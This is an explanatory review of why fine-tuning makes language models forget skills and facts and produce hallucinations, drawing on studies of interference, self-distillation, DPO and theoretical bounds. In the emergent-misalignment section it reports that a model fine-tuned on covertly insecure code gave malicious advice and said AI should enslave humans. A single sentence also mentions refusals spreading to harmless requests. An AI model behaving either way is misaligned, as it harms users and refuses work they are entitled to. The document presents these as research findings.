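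However, people and networks respond differently to the order of training. Flesch and colleagues review an experiment in which people learned which trees would grow in each of two gardens. Leafiness mattered in one garden and branch density in the other. People who practised one garden for hundreds of trials before switching did better on a final mixed test than people who switched gardens from trial to trial. Ordinary networks learn both tasks when the examples alternate, but forget the first when the examples come in blocks. Brain scans after blocked practice showed that people represented the relevant features of the two gardens in planes at right angles, as the Far networks did. People may therefore have ways of separating tasks that ordinary gradient descent lacks.

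### Damage to features and damage to their readout

A network that gives a wrong answer after new training may have lost the old information or merely stopped using it properly. Masip and colleagues distinguish these possibilities by following individual features. Later layers recover a feature's strength with a readout, which has its own direction. New training can change a feature's direction or length, which can cause harm in three ways.

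If one feature rotates towards another, the two overlap more. Each then has less allocated capacity, which is the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself.

A feature fades when its direction becomes shorter. This reduces its capacity only if it overlaps with other features. For example, two features whose directions have length one and a cosine of 0.6 between them each have a capacity of 0.74. If one shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41 and the other's rises to 0.92.

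Misaligned readout occurs when a feature's direction changes but later layers still read the old one. If a feature rotates by 60° without overlapping any other, the old readout picks up only half its signal, since cos 60° = 0.5. Adjusting the readout recovers the rest because no information has been lost, whereas later layers cannot recover lost capacity this way.

In the simplified network that Masip and colleagues analyse, one training example of the new task moves feature i's direction by

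η × (y − ŷ) × f_i × w

where y is the right answer, ŷ is the network's answer, f_i is the feature's strength in the example and w is the new task's readout. A feature that is absent from the new task has f_i = 0 and does not move. The safest new task is therefore one that uses entirely different features. Even then, weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, can make unused features fade. The worst case is a new task that uses the same features in the opposite way, so that evidence for an answer becomes evidence against it. A feature that is active but irrelevant to the new task is also at risk, because training has no reason to preserve it.

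Learning a new task with many outputs is more likely to damage old features than learning a task with one. Each output has its own readout, and training pulls features towards that readout, which leaves fewer directions in which an old feature would be left intact. Masip and colleagues also suspect that depth increases the damage, because a change in any early layer can disturb the features that later layers build from it. These explanations assume that features are directions, which Hewitt's experiments call into question.

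There is evidence that neural networks often stop producing what they learned long before they lose the underlying information. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) used an artificial language with known grammatical rules and fine-tuned models on text that lacked some of them. The models soon stopped producing text that followed the missing rules, but they could still interpret such text and use it for prediction until they had been fine-tuned for much longer. Testing only what a model writes may therefore overstate how much it has forgotten.

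Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four small language models on translation, answering questions, and judging whether a review is positive. To find the components that matter for each task, they estimated how much the output would change if they corrupted the signal between two components. Fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on a different kind of task, and the harm tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more components. To test whether sharing causes the damage, they froze the shared components during fine-tuning, and the models recovered part of the lost performance. This supports the idea that sharing is a cause, but freezing part of a model also limits how much it can change, which might reduce forgetting by itself.

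Li and colleagues also found that the layers that changed most were often not the ones that mattered most for the task. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Its direction is more informative. In terms of the loss, the update rule means that one training step on a new example changes the loss on an old one by roughly

−η × (gradient on the old example · gradient on the new example)

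so the old loss rises when the two gradients point in opposite directions. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) used this to predict which questions a model would forget. It took the questions whose gradients opposed the new training and ranked them by how strongly they did so. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the most strongly opposed third contained 137 forgotten questions from a general knowledge test, and the most weakly opposed third contained 4. On a medical test the figures were 113 and 37. For a single small step the link is a matter of arithmetic, but it was not obvious that it would still separate the forgotten questions from the others after many steps.

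### Why studies disagree about similarity

Several studies find that networks forget an old task most when the new one is moderately similar to it. In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues reported this for networks that classify photographs. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) reproduced the result in smaller networks and derived it mathematically for a network that learns to imitate two others in turn. That network had separate output weights for each task, so learning the second task could not overwrite the first task's output weights and could only disturb the features that both tasks used.

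Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied linear models in a setting where a single rule fits every task and only the inputs differ. After a model has learned two tasks once each, the largest possible squared error on the first is ρ² − ρ⁴, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the tasks. The example above gave the same curve, but for the change in the answer rather than the squared error. Doan and colleagues had concluded that more similar tasks carry a greater risk, which Evron and colleagues attribute to a looser bound.

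If the model keeps alternating between the two tasks, the angle between them that causes the most forgetting shrinks from 45° after one round to about 13° after ten. Nearly identical tasks become the most troublesome because each turn of training corrects so little of the remaining error. The worst possible error also falls more than tenfold over those ten rounds, so the problem is more slow progress than severe damage. Forgetting can be much worse in a long series of tasks that the model is trained on only once each. Evron and colleagues constructed such series, in which neighbouring tasks are similar but most tasks lie almost at right angles to the final one, and showed that a model can forget nearly everything by the end.

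In two studies, forgetting increased as tasks became less similar, with no peak at intermediate similarity. Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, studied simulated electrical circuits that learn by adjusting how well each connection conducts. In task A, the circuit had to output 1 volt when the experimenter applied a voltage to one terminal and 0 volts when the voltage was on the other. Task B used the same two inputs, with targets that ranged from identical to task A's to fully reversed. Forgetting rose steadily as the targets moved apart. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, studied networks that classify photographs and handwritten digits.

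Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate the similarity of the inputs from the similarity of the required answers, as Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, does. Hiratani's linear model learns two random tasks, whose inputs have a correlation of r and whose answers have a correlation of s. After the second task, the average squared error on the first is

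r² × (1 + r² − 2rs)

on a scale where an untrained model has an error of 1. This is the change ρ(y − ρ) from the two-example model, squared and averaged over many random tasks. The benefit that the first task brings to the second is r × (2s − r), where 1 means that the model can do the second task perfectly before training on it.

| Similarity of inputs (r) | Similarity of answers (s) | Error on old task | Benefit to new task |
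|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

A model keeps its skill at an old task if the new task's inputs have little in common with the old ones, whatever the answers are. But if the inputs are the same and the answers unrelated, the model ends up worse at the old task than if it had never trained. Hiratani found the same asymmetry in a network trained on pictures of digits. Shuffling the pixels between tasks left performance on the old task largely intact, but changing the required answers pushed it below chance.

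Ibrahim kept the inputs identical (r = 1) and changed only the answers. Hiratani's formula then becomes 2 × (1 − s), a straight line, so forgetting should grow steadily with the difference between the answers, as Ibrahim found. Evron and colleagues kept the rule fixed (s = 1) and changed the inputs. They found that forgetting rose and then fell as the inputs became less similar. Hiratani's formula also gives this pattern, with the peak at r = 0.5.

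The experiment of Holton and colleagues fits this scheme less well. They changed the rule, as Ibrahim changed the targets, yet the most different rule caused the least interference. This is probably because task B had new plants, which a network could represent in a separate plane when the old one was of no use. Ibrahim's circuits received the same inputs in both tasks and had to give different answers, so they could not separate the tasks this way. Interference depends on how much the network's representations overlap, and this can depend on the answers that the network has to learn.

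The digit experiment of Cao and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the others. It changed only the inputs, by reshuffling 0, 40 or 100 per cent of the pixel positions, so forgetting would be expected to peak at intermediate similarity. Instead, average accuracy on earlier tasks rose by 0.6 percentage points at 0 per cent, and fell by 4.5 points at 40 per cent and 5.5 at 100 per cent. One possible reason is that the network learned the variable task last, after four others had already disturbed the first. At 0 per cent, this last task used the same arrangement of pixels as the first, so the network could relearn what it had lost. The result may therefore reflect relearning rather than how much a similar task damages a fresh memory. Testing only three levels of similarity could also miss a peak, and the figures average over all the earlier tasks, not just the one whose similarity varied.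 Cao and colleagues' theory cannot settle the matter, because it gives only upper limits on forgetting, which they acknowledge cannot capture a peak.

The same study found that the amount of training strongly affected accuracy on earlier tasks, which rose by 3 points on average when the networks were trained on 1,500 digits per task but fell by nearly 16 with 5,000. Two studies can therefore disagree about the effect of similarity partly because one trained its networks for longer on the new task.

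### Reducing the damage

Elastic weight consolidation, which dates from 2017, slows down changes to the weights that matter most for the old task. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

λ × Σ_k F_k × (new weight k − old weight k)²

F_k measures how sensitive the old task's outputs are to weight k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the sparrow and penguin example, the network has weights of 1 and 0 after learning sparrows, and only the first weight affects its answer for sparrows. Ordinary training on penguins changes the weights to 0.36 and −0.48, which ruins the answer for sparrows. With a strong penalty on changing the first weight, training changes the second instead and reaches the weights that fit both animals, 1 and −1.33.

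This works neatly because sparrows depend on a single weight. If the network had learned penguins first, both weights would matter, and a separate penalty on each would also resist harmless changes to the two weights, whose effects on penguins cancel out. A fuller version of the method penalises combinations of weights. In Hiratani's model, it preserved the old task perfectly, however similar the tasks were, without reducing the benefit to the new one. Separate penalties were much less reliable in that model, although they did better in a network trained on digits.

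No penalty can help when two tasks require different answers to the same input. Ibrahim tried a penalty of the same type on the reversed tasks. It cut forgetting from 0.26 to 0.04, but the loss on the new task rose from 0.19 to 0.46. A stronger penalty that treated all weights alike gave almost the same figures. The circuit had mostly failed to learn the new task rather than learning to combine the two.

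Another approach is to reduce the overlap. In Hiratani's model, switching on a random half of the inputs for each task halves r. For tasks with identical inputs and unrelated answers, the error on the old task then falls from 2 to 0.31. But if the answers are also identical, the benefit to the new task falls from 1 to 0.75. Engineers can also mix old examples into the new training, which is called replay, or have a model restate new material in its own words before learning from it, which is a form of self-distillation.

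How much a current language model forgets when it learns a new skill seems to depend heavily on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and *RL's Razor* (2025) both found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* also found that a model forgets more the more its output probabilities on the new task differ from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.

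Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method A in 60 per cent of attempts, by method B in 1 per cent, and otherwise fails. Reinforcement learning can raise its score by making it use method A more often. Training it to imitate a textbook that uses method B requires a much larger change to the model, even if the final score is the same.

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and can penalise wrong ones. *RL's Razor* separated these two factors by comparing four training methods on science questions. Two methods used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller KL divergence. Learning from wrong answers did not reduce the divergence.

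Reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation may depend on how varied the model's behaviour is initially. *Retaining by Doing* examined a simple mathematical model that represents the range of answers as one bell curve or a mixture of several. Imitation could cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the starting point was a single curve, but reinforcement learning preserved old skills better when there were several, which is probably closer to a language model with many skills.

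### Emergent misalignment

The KL divergence predicts how much a model will forget, but not which of its other behaviours will change. An account based on similarity should predict which ones, but emergent misalignment is a hard case for it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. Surface similarity would not have predicted this, because requests for code do not look like questions about the future of humanity. The broad change did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a lesson on security, so something like the intention behind the code seems to have spread. A similarity account can explain this if bad code and bad advice both depend on a shared feature,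 such as a tendency to harm the user. K, the measure of how far two outputs depend on the same weights, should then be high between them before the fine-tuning starts, but unless someone measures it in advance, the shared feature is only an explanation after the fact.

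## Why teaching a model new facts corrupts similar old ones

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's knowledge of individual facts. Companies often fine-tune language models on questions with written answers, some of which contain facts that are new to the model. Researchers had long suspected that this encourages hallucination, because it trains the model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). After learning new facts, the model gave wrong answers to questions it had previously got right.

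The researchers tested what the model already knew by asking it each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. A fact counted as highly known if the model's top answer was right every time, and as maybe known if it was right only sometimes. A fact was unknown if the model never got it right, even in 160 further answers sampled at random. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions, varying the share of unknown facts.

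The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. They did little harm while it had hardly learned them, and the damage grew as it did. A simple formula accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy on new questions:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities in brackets are shares of the whole training set. The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown. In that case, accuracy on highly known facts was 95.6 per cent if training stopped at the best point, but 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the data.

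*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set rose to 93 per cent as the model got used to the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. A model trained on the known facts alone finished at 96 per cent, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, lost 11 to 12 points.

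### Three possible causes

One explanation is that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, so it learns a habit of answering whether or not it has the information. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this view because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of question. Learning where unfamiliar places are located, for example, could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. If a habit is the cause, unfamiliar facts of any kind should do about the same harm.

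Another possible explanation is that the model runs out of capacity and new facts displace old ones. If so, the damage should affect all kinds of old facts and grow with the number of new facts, whatever the new facts are about.

The remaining possible explanation is interference. If it is correct, new facts should mostly damage old facts about similar subjects, and even many new facts about very different subjects should do little harm.

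### Invented cities and random codes

To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The wording of the questions and the choice of countries were the same for both. The experiment used from 1,000 to a million new facts, and the model learned all of them in every version.

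When the new facts used city-like names, accuracy on old facts fell by several points even at the smallest scale, and by 39 points with a million facts. When they used random codes, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale. The form of the answers made almost no difference. With invented names or codes as answers instead of real countries, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points for a million city-like names and by about 4 points for a million random codes.

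They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with fragments of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's representations of each kind of name resembled those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Subjects of the new facts | Average cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
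|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more a set of new facts overlapped with the old ones, the more damage it did, and the researchers could measure the overlap in advance. This is good evidence for interference, and it passes the location test for whole sets of new facts. The researchers did not try a stricter version of the test, which would predict which individual cities the model gets wrong.

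A habit of guessing can't explain these results alone, because names and codes gave the model equal practice at answering without a basis. But the habit could be selective, with the model learning to guess about anything that looks like a place name and treating codes as a separate case. The experiment also tested only questions the model could answer, and a habit of guessing should matter most for those it can't answer, where it ought to abstain. The habit may therefore still be an important cause of other hallucinations. The spread to unrelated questions that Gekhman and colleagues observed is also hard to assign to one cause. Unknown facts did less harm there, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3, as one would expect from lower overlap, but the researchers did not measure the overlap.

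A shortage of capacity is unlikely to have caused the 39-point loss in these experiments. If there are about 200 possible countries, each new fact takes about 7.6 bits, so a million facts take 7.6 million bits, or one bit for every 200 of the model's weights. Capacity could still matter in a model that is nearly full.

The experiment was also limited to one small model and one kind of fact, which country a place is in. It taught the model invented facts, which Gekhman and colleagues had avoided because they worried that these might behave differently from real ones. The city-like names also share spelling with real names, so the results do not show whether the damage comes from similar meaning or shared pieces of words. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece, and that dozens of other "Berg" places are in other countries, may simply weaken "Berg" as a clue to Bergamo's location, which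 would still be interference, but of a more superficial kind.

### Facts in an associative memory

Kaplan and colleagues use a simplified model of how a network stores facts to explain why overlap should matter. The model is an associative memory, which stores pairs of items and uses one item to retrieve the other. The subject of a fact, such as Milan, has a representation k, called its key. Each possible answer, such as Italy, has an output direction u.

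To store the fact that Milan is in Italy, the memory multiplies every entry of Italy's output direction by every entry of Milan's key, which gives a grid of numbers written u_Italy k_Milanᵀ. The whole memory is the sum of these grids over all stored facts:

W = Σ u kᵀ

To look up Milan, the model multiplies W by Milan's key and compares the result with each country's output direction. The score of a country y is

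score of y for Milan = Σ (u_y · u) × (k · k_Milan)

where the sum again runs over all stored facts, each with its own u and k. The country with the highest score is the answer. If all the keys were at right angles, only Milan's own fact would contribute. Because they overlap, every stored fact contributes in proportion to the overlap between its subject and Milan.

Now the model trains on a new fact, that Bergadena is in Greece. If the keys stay fixed, one step of gradient descent changes the memory by

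change in W = η × (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

where ū is the average of all the countries' output directions, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The change has the same form as a stored fact, so the new fact goes into the same memory as the old ones. It shrinks as the model becomes sure that the answer is Greece, because ū then approaches u_Greece. This may be why the damage levels off once the model has learned the new facts.

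The same change affects the lookup for Milan. The score of country y moves by

η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

The term in square brackets depends only on the new fact and the candidate answer. It raises the score of Greece and lowers the scores of whichever countries the model had been guessing. How much of this change carries over to Milan depends on the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. The same combination of overlap and error spread refusals to harmless requests in the study by Lu and colleagues.

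For example, suppose Milan scores 2 for Italy and 1 for Greece, and the model is evenly split between the two countries for Bergadena, an invented Greek city. Let the learning rate η be 1, let the output directions be at right angles with length one, and let the overlap between Bergadena and Milan be 0.7. One training step on Bergadena raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.35 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.35, which shrinks Italy's lead from 1 to 0.3. Training on a second invented Greek city with the same overlap and the same even split would put Greece ahead by 0.4, so the model would place Milan in Greece. If the overlap were 0.1, as it might be for a random code, changing the answer would take eleven such facts.

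In the experiment, the new places belonged to many different countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancelled. The remaining disturbance grows with √(S/d), where S is the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan and all the new subjects and d is the number of dimensions. The probability of forgetting a fact is then a decreasing function of

m / (η √(S/d))

where m is the margin by which the correct answer originally led. A fact is more at risk if it had a small margin, if there are many new facts, or if their subjects overlap strongly with its own.

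Another of the study's results fits the prediction about margins. When the 1.5-billion-weight model learned 8,000 real but unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known facts fell by about 13 percentage points. Its accuracy on maybe known facts, which presumably had smaller margins, fell by about 21 points, from 64 to 43 per cent. The two larger models showed a similar difference.

The formula predicts damage less well when the number of new facts and the overlap both vary. A million random codes with an average cosine of 0.45 give S a value of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 city-like names, S cannot exceed 10,000, even if every overlap is perfect. The codes should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of at most about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. This may be because much of the cosine comes from something all inputs share. The researchers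 balanced the countries across the new facts, so pushes through this common part would raise all countries about equally and leave their order unchanged. The damage would then depend on the overlap beyond the common part, which the raw cosine does not isolate. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative.

Their measurements also conflict with the assumption that keys stay fixed. In a middle layer, the representations of old subjects moved by a cosine distance of about 0.05 when the model learned facts about random codes, and by about 0.11 when it learned facts about city-like names. With the city-like names, the old cities' representations moved away from those of the invented cities. Some of the damage may therefore come from changes to the keys, which the formula leaves out.

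### How answers spread between questions

The associative memory also suggests that when a model misplaces Milan, it should tend to choose a country it has learned for similar invented cities. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers but did not report which countries the model chose. Ren and Sutherland come closer to testing this, because they tracked the probabilities of particular alternative answers during fine-tuning.

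Their analysis, which Ren sets out at greater length, applies the update rule for language models. Besides the error and the similarity K, the rule includes a factor that keeps the probabilities adding up to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of others.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned six small models, with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 prompts paired with replies that people had preferred. For 500 of the prompts, they also measured the probability of several replies other than the target reply. Rewordings of the target became more probable at first because they were similar to it. This effect faded as the model learned the target, and competition for probability then made the rewordings less probable. Scrambled versions of the target were too unlike it to benefit, so they became less probable from the start.

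By contrast, when a reply was correct for a different training prompt, its probability as a reply to the wrong prompt kept rising throughout training, though more slowly than that of the right reply. It rose both because the reply resembled the right one and because the model was also trained to give it in response to its own prompt. The second effect is stronger when the two prompts are similar.

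A model could therefore answer one question with material that belongs to another. In Ren's example, a model tries to import "fscore" from a widely used programming library that has no such function. The name may have appeared in forum posts about calculating F-scores with the library. This explanation of hallucination remains a hypothesis because the experiments measured probabilities, not false statements. The probability of a misplaced answer can rise steadily but remain too low for the model to produce that answer.

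### The squeezing effect

Some training methods also make certain answers less probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model a better and a worse answer to each prompt and trains it to widen the gap between their probabilities. Researchers noticed that if DPO runs for too long, even the better answer becomes less probable. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to a "squeezing effect".

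A network turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a simple version of their model, a training step against an unwanted answer whose probability is p lowers that answer's score by η × (1 − p). The step also raises every other answer's score by η times that answer's own probability, so the most probable of the other answers gains most. The table shows one step against answer D with η = 1.

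| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% |
| D (unwanted) | 1% | 0.2% |

D had little probability to lose, but the training step against D lowered B's probability by more than six points and C's by more than three, and all of that probability moved to A. The effect is strongest when the unwanted answer is already improbable. If A is itself false, training the model not to say D makes it more likely to say A.

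When the experimenters applied DPO after ten passes of ordinary fine-tuning, nearly all the replies they tracked lost probability, including the preferred ones. The probability went to the tokens that were already most likely. Ren suggests that this is why such models sometimes repeat themselves. An equal push towards the better answer would cancel the effect if both answers were a single token. In longer answers, only the opening cancels neatly, because each later token follows different text. Ren proposes fine-tuning on both answers first, so that the worse one is not already improbable when DPO begins.

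### Protecting old facts

If a model doesn't need the new facts, the simplest protection is to keep it from learning them. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early or removing unknown facts from the training set avoided most of the harm. They also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 56 to 59 per cent of the test questions, and its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8 per cent however long it trained. We can't tell from this result which explanation is right, because the change removed both the practice at guessing and the new facts.

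Kaplan and colleagues obtained a similar result by training only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned the question format but only 1 per cent of the new facts, and it kept 93 per cent accuracy on the old ones. Training only the blocks of neurons caused as much forgetting as training the whole model.

Their method for learning new facts safely is a form of self-distillation. They first fine-tune the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and save a frozen copy. They then train on known and new facts together, with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions:

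loss = loss on the correct answers + λ × KL(frozen copy ‖ model in training)

The KL divergence here covers every possible next token. With λ = 1, accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points in ordinary fine-tuning. The table compares this with several methods that restrict the weights instead, using the best setting found for each.

| Method | Old facts correct | New facts learned |
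|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Strong weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The associative memory may explain the difference. Only adding "Bergadena is in Greece" risks corrupting the stored fact about Milan, but adding "Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece" can require just as large a change in the weights. A penalty on the size of that change therefore cannot distinguish the two. A penalty on changes in predictions acts directly on the scores. Milan isn't in the training data, but keeping the predictions for similar places stable should also stabilise those for Milan.

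A further experiment supports this reasoning. When the penalty covered only the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy gave the highest probability, a small fraction of the vocabulary, forgetting was still only about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, it was about 10 points, the same as with no penalty. The protection seems to come from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

The comparison is less fair to elastic weight consolidation, which needs the old training data to identify the weights it should protect. The researchers did not have that data, so they used a sample of known facts instead. A stronger setting raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9 per cent, but the model then learned only 44.4 per cent of the new ones. They did not try the fuller version, which penalises changes to combinations of weights and worked perfectly in Hiratani's linear model.

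Self-distillation also worked in the two larger models, reducing the loss of accuracy from 11–12 points to 2–3. The differences were smaller on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered accuracy on old facts by 7.4 points from its peak, and self-distillation lowered it by 1.7. But accuracy had risen earlier in training, so after ordinary fine-tuning it was only 2.6 points below where it started, or about six answers on the 229 test questions.

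### Lost facts and failed recall

As with skills, a wrong answer after fine-tuning does not prove that the model has lost the fact. Both groups of researchers count lost facts and failed recall alike as hallucinations, but one of Kaplan and colleagues' results suggests that failed recall is at least part of the problem. They tested weakly known facts, which the model never gives as its top answer in the initial test but sometimes produces when it samples at random. Fine-tuning on highly known facts alone reduced accuracy on the weakly known ones from about 16 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent, even though the model had no new facts to store. When the training set also included unknown facts, accuracy fell only to about 14 per cent. The researchers suggest that practice on easy facts strengthens a way of retrieving them that works badly for obscure ones.

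## Why limited data and limited memory produce false facts

A language model can also produce false statements about subjects that later training has not affected. The fact may be missing from its training data, or the model may have stored too little information to distinguish the fact from a plausible alternative. More data helps with the first problem but can make the second worse.

### Facts that appear only once

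Some facts follow no rule, so a model can learn them only by coming across them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the example of who ate what for lunch, where and when. People write such sentences, so a model that predicts text well has to give them some probability. But a sentence of this kind that the model makes up is almost certainly false, because there are far more possible lunches than actual ones.

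How often this happens depends on how many of the facts in circulation are missing from the training data. Statisticians can estimate this with a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If we pick one of 1,000 statements at random, the probability that its fact appears in none of the other 999 is exactly the share of the 1,000 statements whose fact occurs only once. The chosen statement stands in for a future one, so if 200 of the 1,000 contain a fact that occurs only once, about 20 per cent of future statements will contain a fact that is new to the model.

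Kalai and Vempala proved that, whatever method a model learns by, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when n is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Miscalibration is how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability occur that often, on average, in real text.

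The theorem assumes an idealised world in which each document contains at most one fact, all the training data are true, nothing changes over time, and the model writes without a prompt. Errors in the data or misleading prompts would probably lead to more false facts. A more restrictive assumption is that all statements absent from training are equally likely to be true, so that the model has no pattern to guide its guesses.

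The facts seen once indicate how much the model has not seen. They are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may remember them perfectly. Collecting more data may not reduce their share. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are very common and most are rare, the fraction that appears exactly once often stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

The theorem does not explain mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or mistakes about facts that appear many times. Most published articles appear many times, because authors and indexes list them repeatedly, so the theorem does not explain invented references either. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible explanation.

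### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general result by comparing two tasks. One is to generate valid statements, and the other is to judge whether a given statement is valid. In the judging test, half of the statements are valid ones, drawn with the frequency they have in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability greater than 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Then

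error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

In the proof, twice the judging error equals the share of valid text that the model rejects plus the share of possible errors that it accepts, because valid statements and errors each make up half the test. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates accepted errors at a rate at least equal to their share of all possible errors. If δ is zero, the model also generates rejected statements as often as they occur in real text. At most V of these statements are valid, and none has a probability above 1/E. Valid rejected statements therefore make up at most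 V/E of the model's output, and the other rejected statements it generates must be errors.

Ordinary training tends to make δ small because, when δ is not zero, gradient descent can reduce the loss by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements together.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday. If users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, about 20 per cent of their questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen. For these people, the model cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If it rejects every date for them, it will misjudge 20 per cent of the valid half of the test, or 10 per cent of the whole. If it accepts every date, it will misjudge the same share of the invalid half. Doubling this 10 per cent gives 20 per cent, so the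 model should give a false birthday in response to about one question in five.

Kalai and colleagues also proved a version that includes prompts and the answer "I don't know". With N training examples, the error rate is then at least

share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

again with a probability of at least 99 per cent. For a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples, this gives a minimum of 18.0 per cent. There is also a calibrated learning method whose error rate is at most about 20.1 per cent, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. With a million examples, the allowance for chance is much larger and the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7 per cent.

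These percentages are shares of statements and questions, not of people. If a training set mentions 200 people's birthdays once each and 100 other people's birthdays eight times each, the birthdays mentioned once belong to two thirds of the people but make up only 20 per cent of the 1,000 statements.

The theory partly predicts where errors will occur, since it implies that a model will make more mistakes about obscure people's birthdays than about Einstein's. It can't predict which wrong date the model will give, because under the theory all 364 are equally likely.

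The inequality between judging and generating also applies to errors not caused by missing data. For example, some older language models predicted each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model cannot use the earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because the pronoun is too far back. If both are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

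### Whether giving up calibration helps

These theorems imply that a model that never makes such errors must be badly calibrated. Kalai and Vempala point out that GPT-4's later training, which aimed partly to reduce hallucination, also worsened its calibration. This might suggest that calibration is the real cause of hallucination.

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, in Kalai and Vempala's idealised world, poor calibration reduces hallucination only if it makes the model repeat more of what it has seen. They look at the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. If at most one in a million unseen statements is true, one of their bounds implies that, with 99 per cent probability, at least 99.99 per cent of the model's new statements are false. If the model spreads its guesses over many new statements,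 almost all of them are false, and if it concentrates them on a few, those are probably false too.

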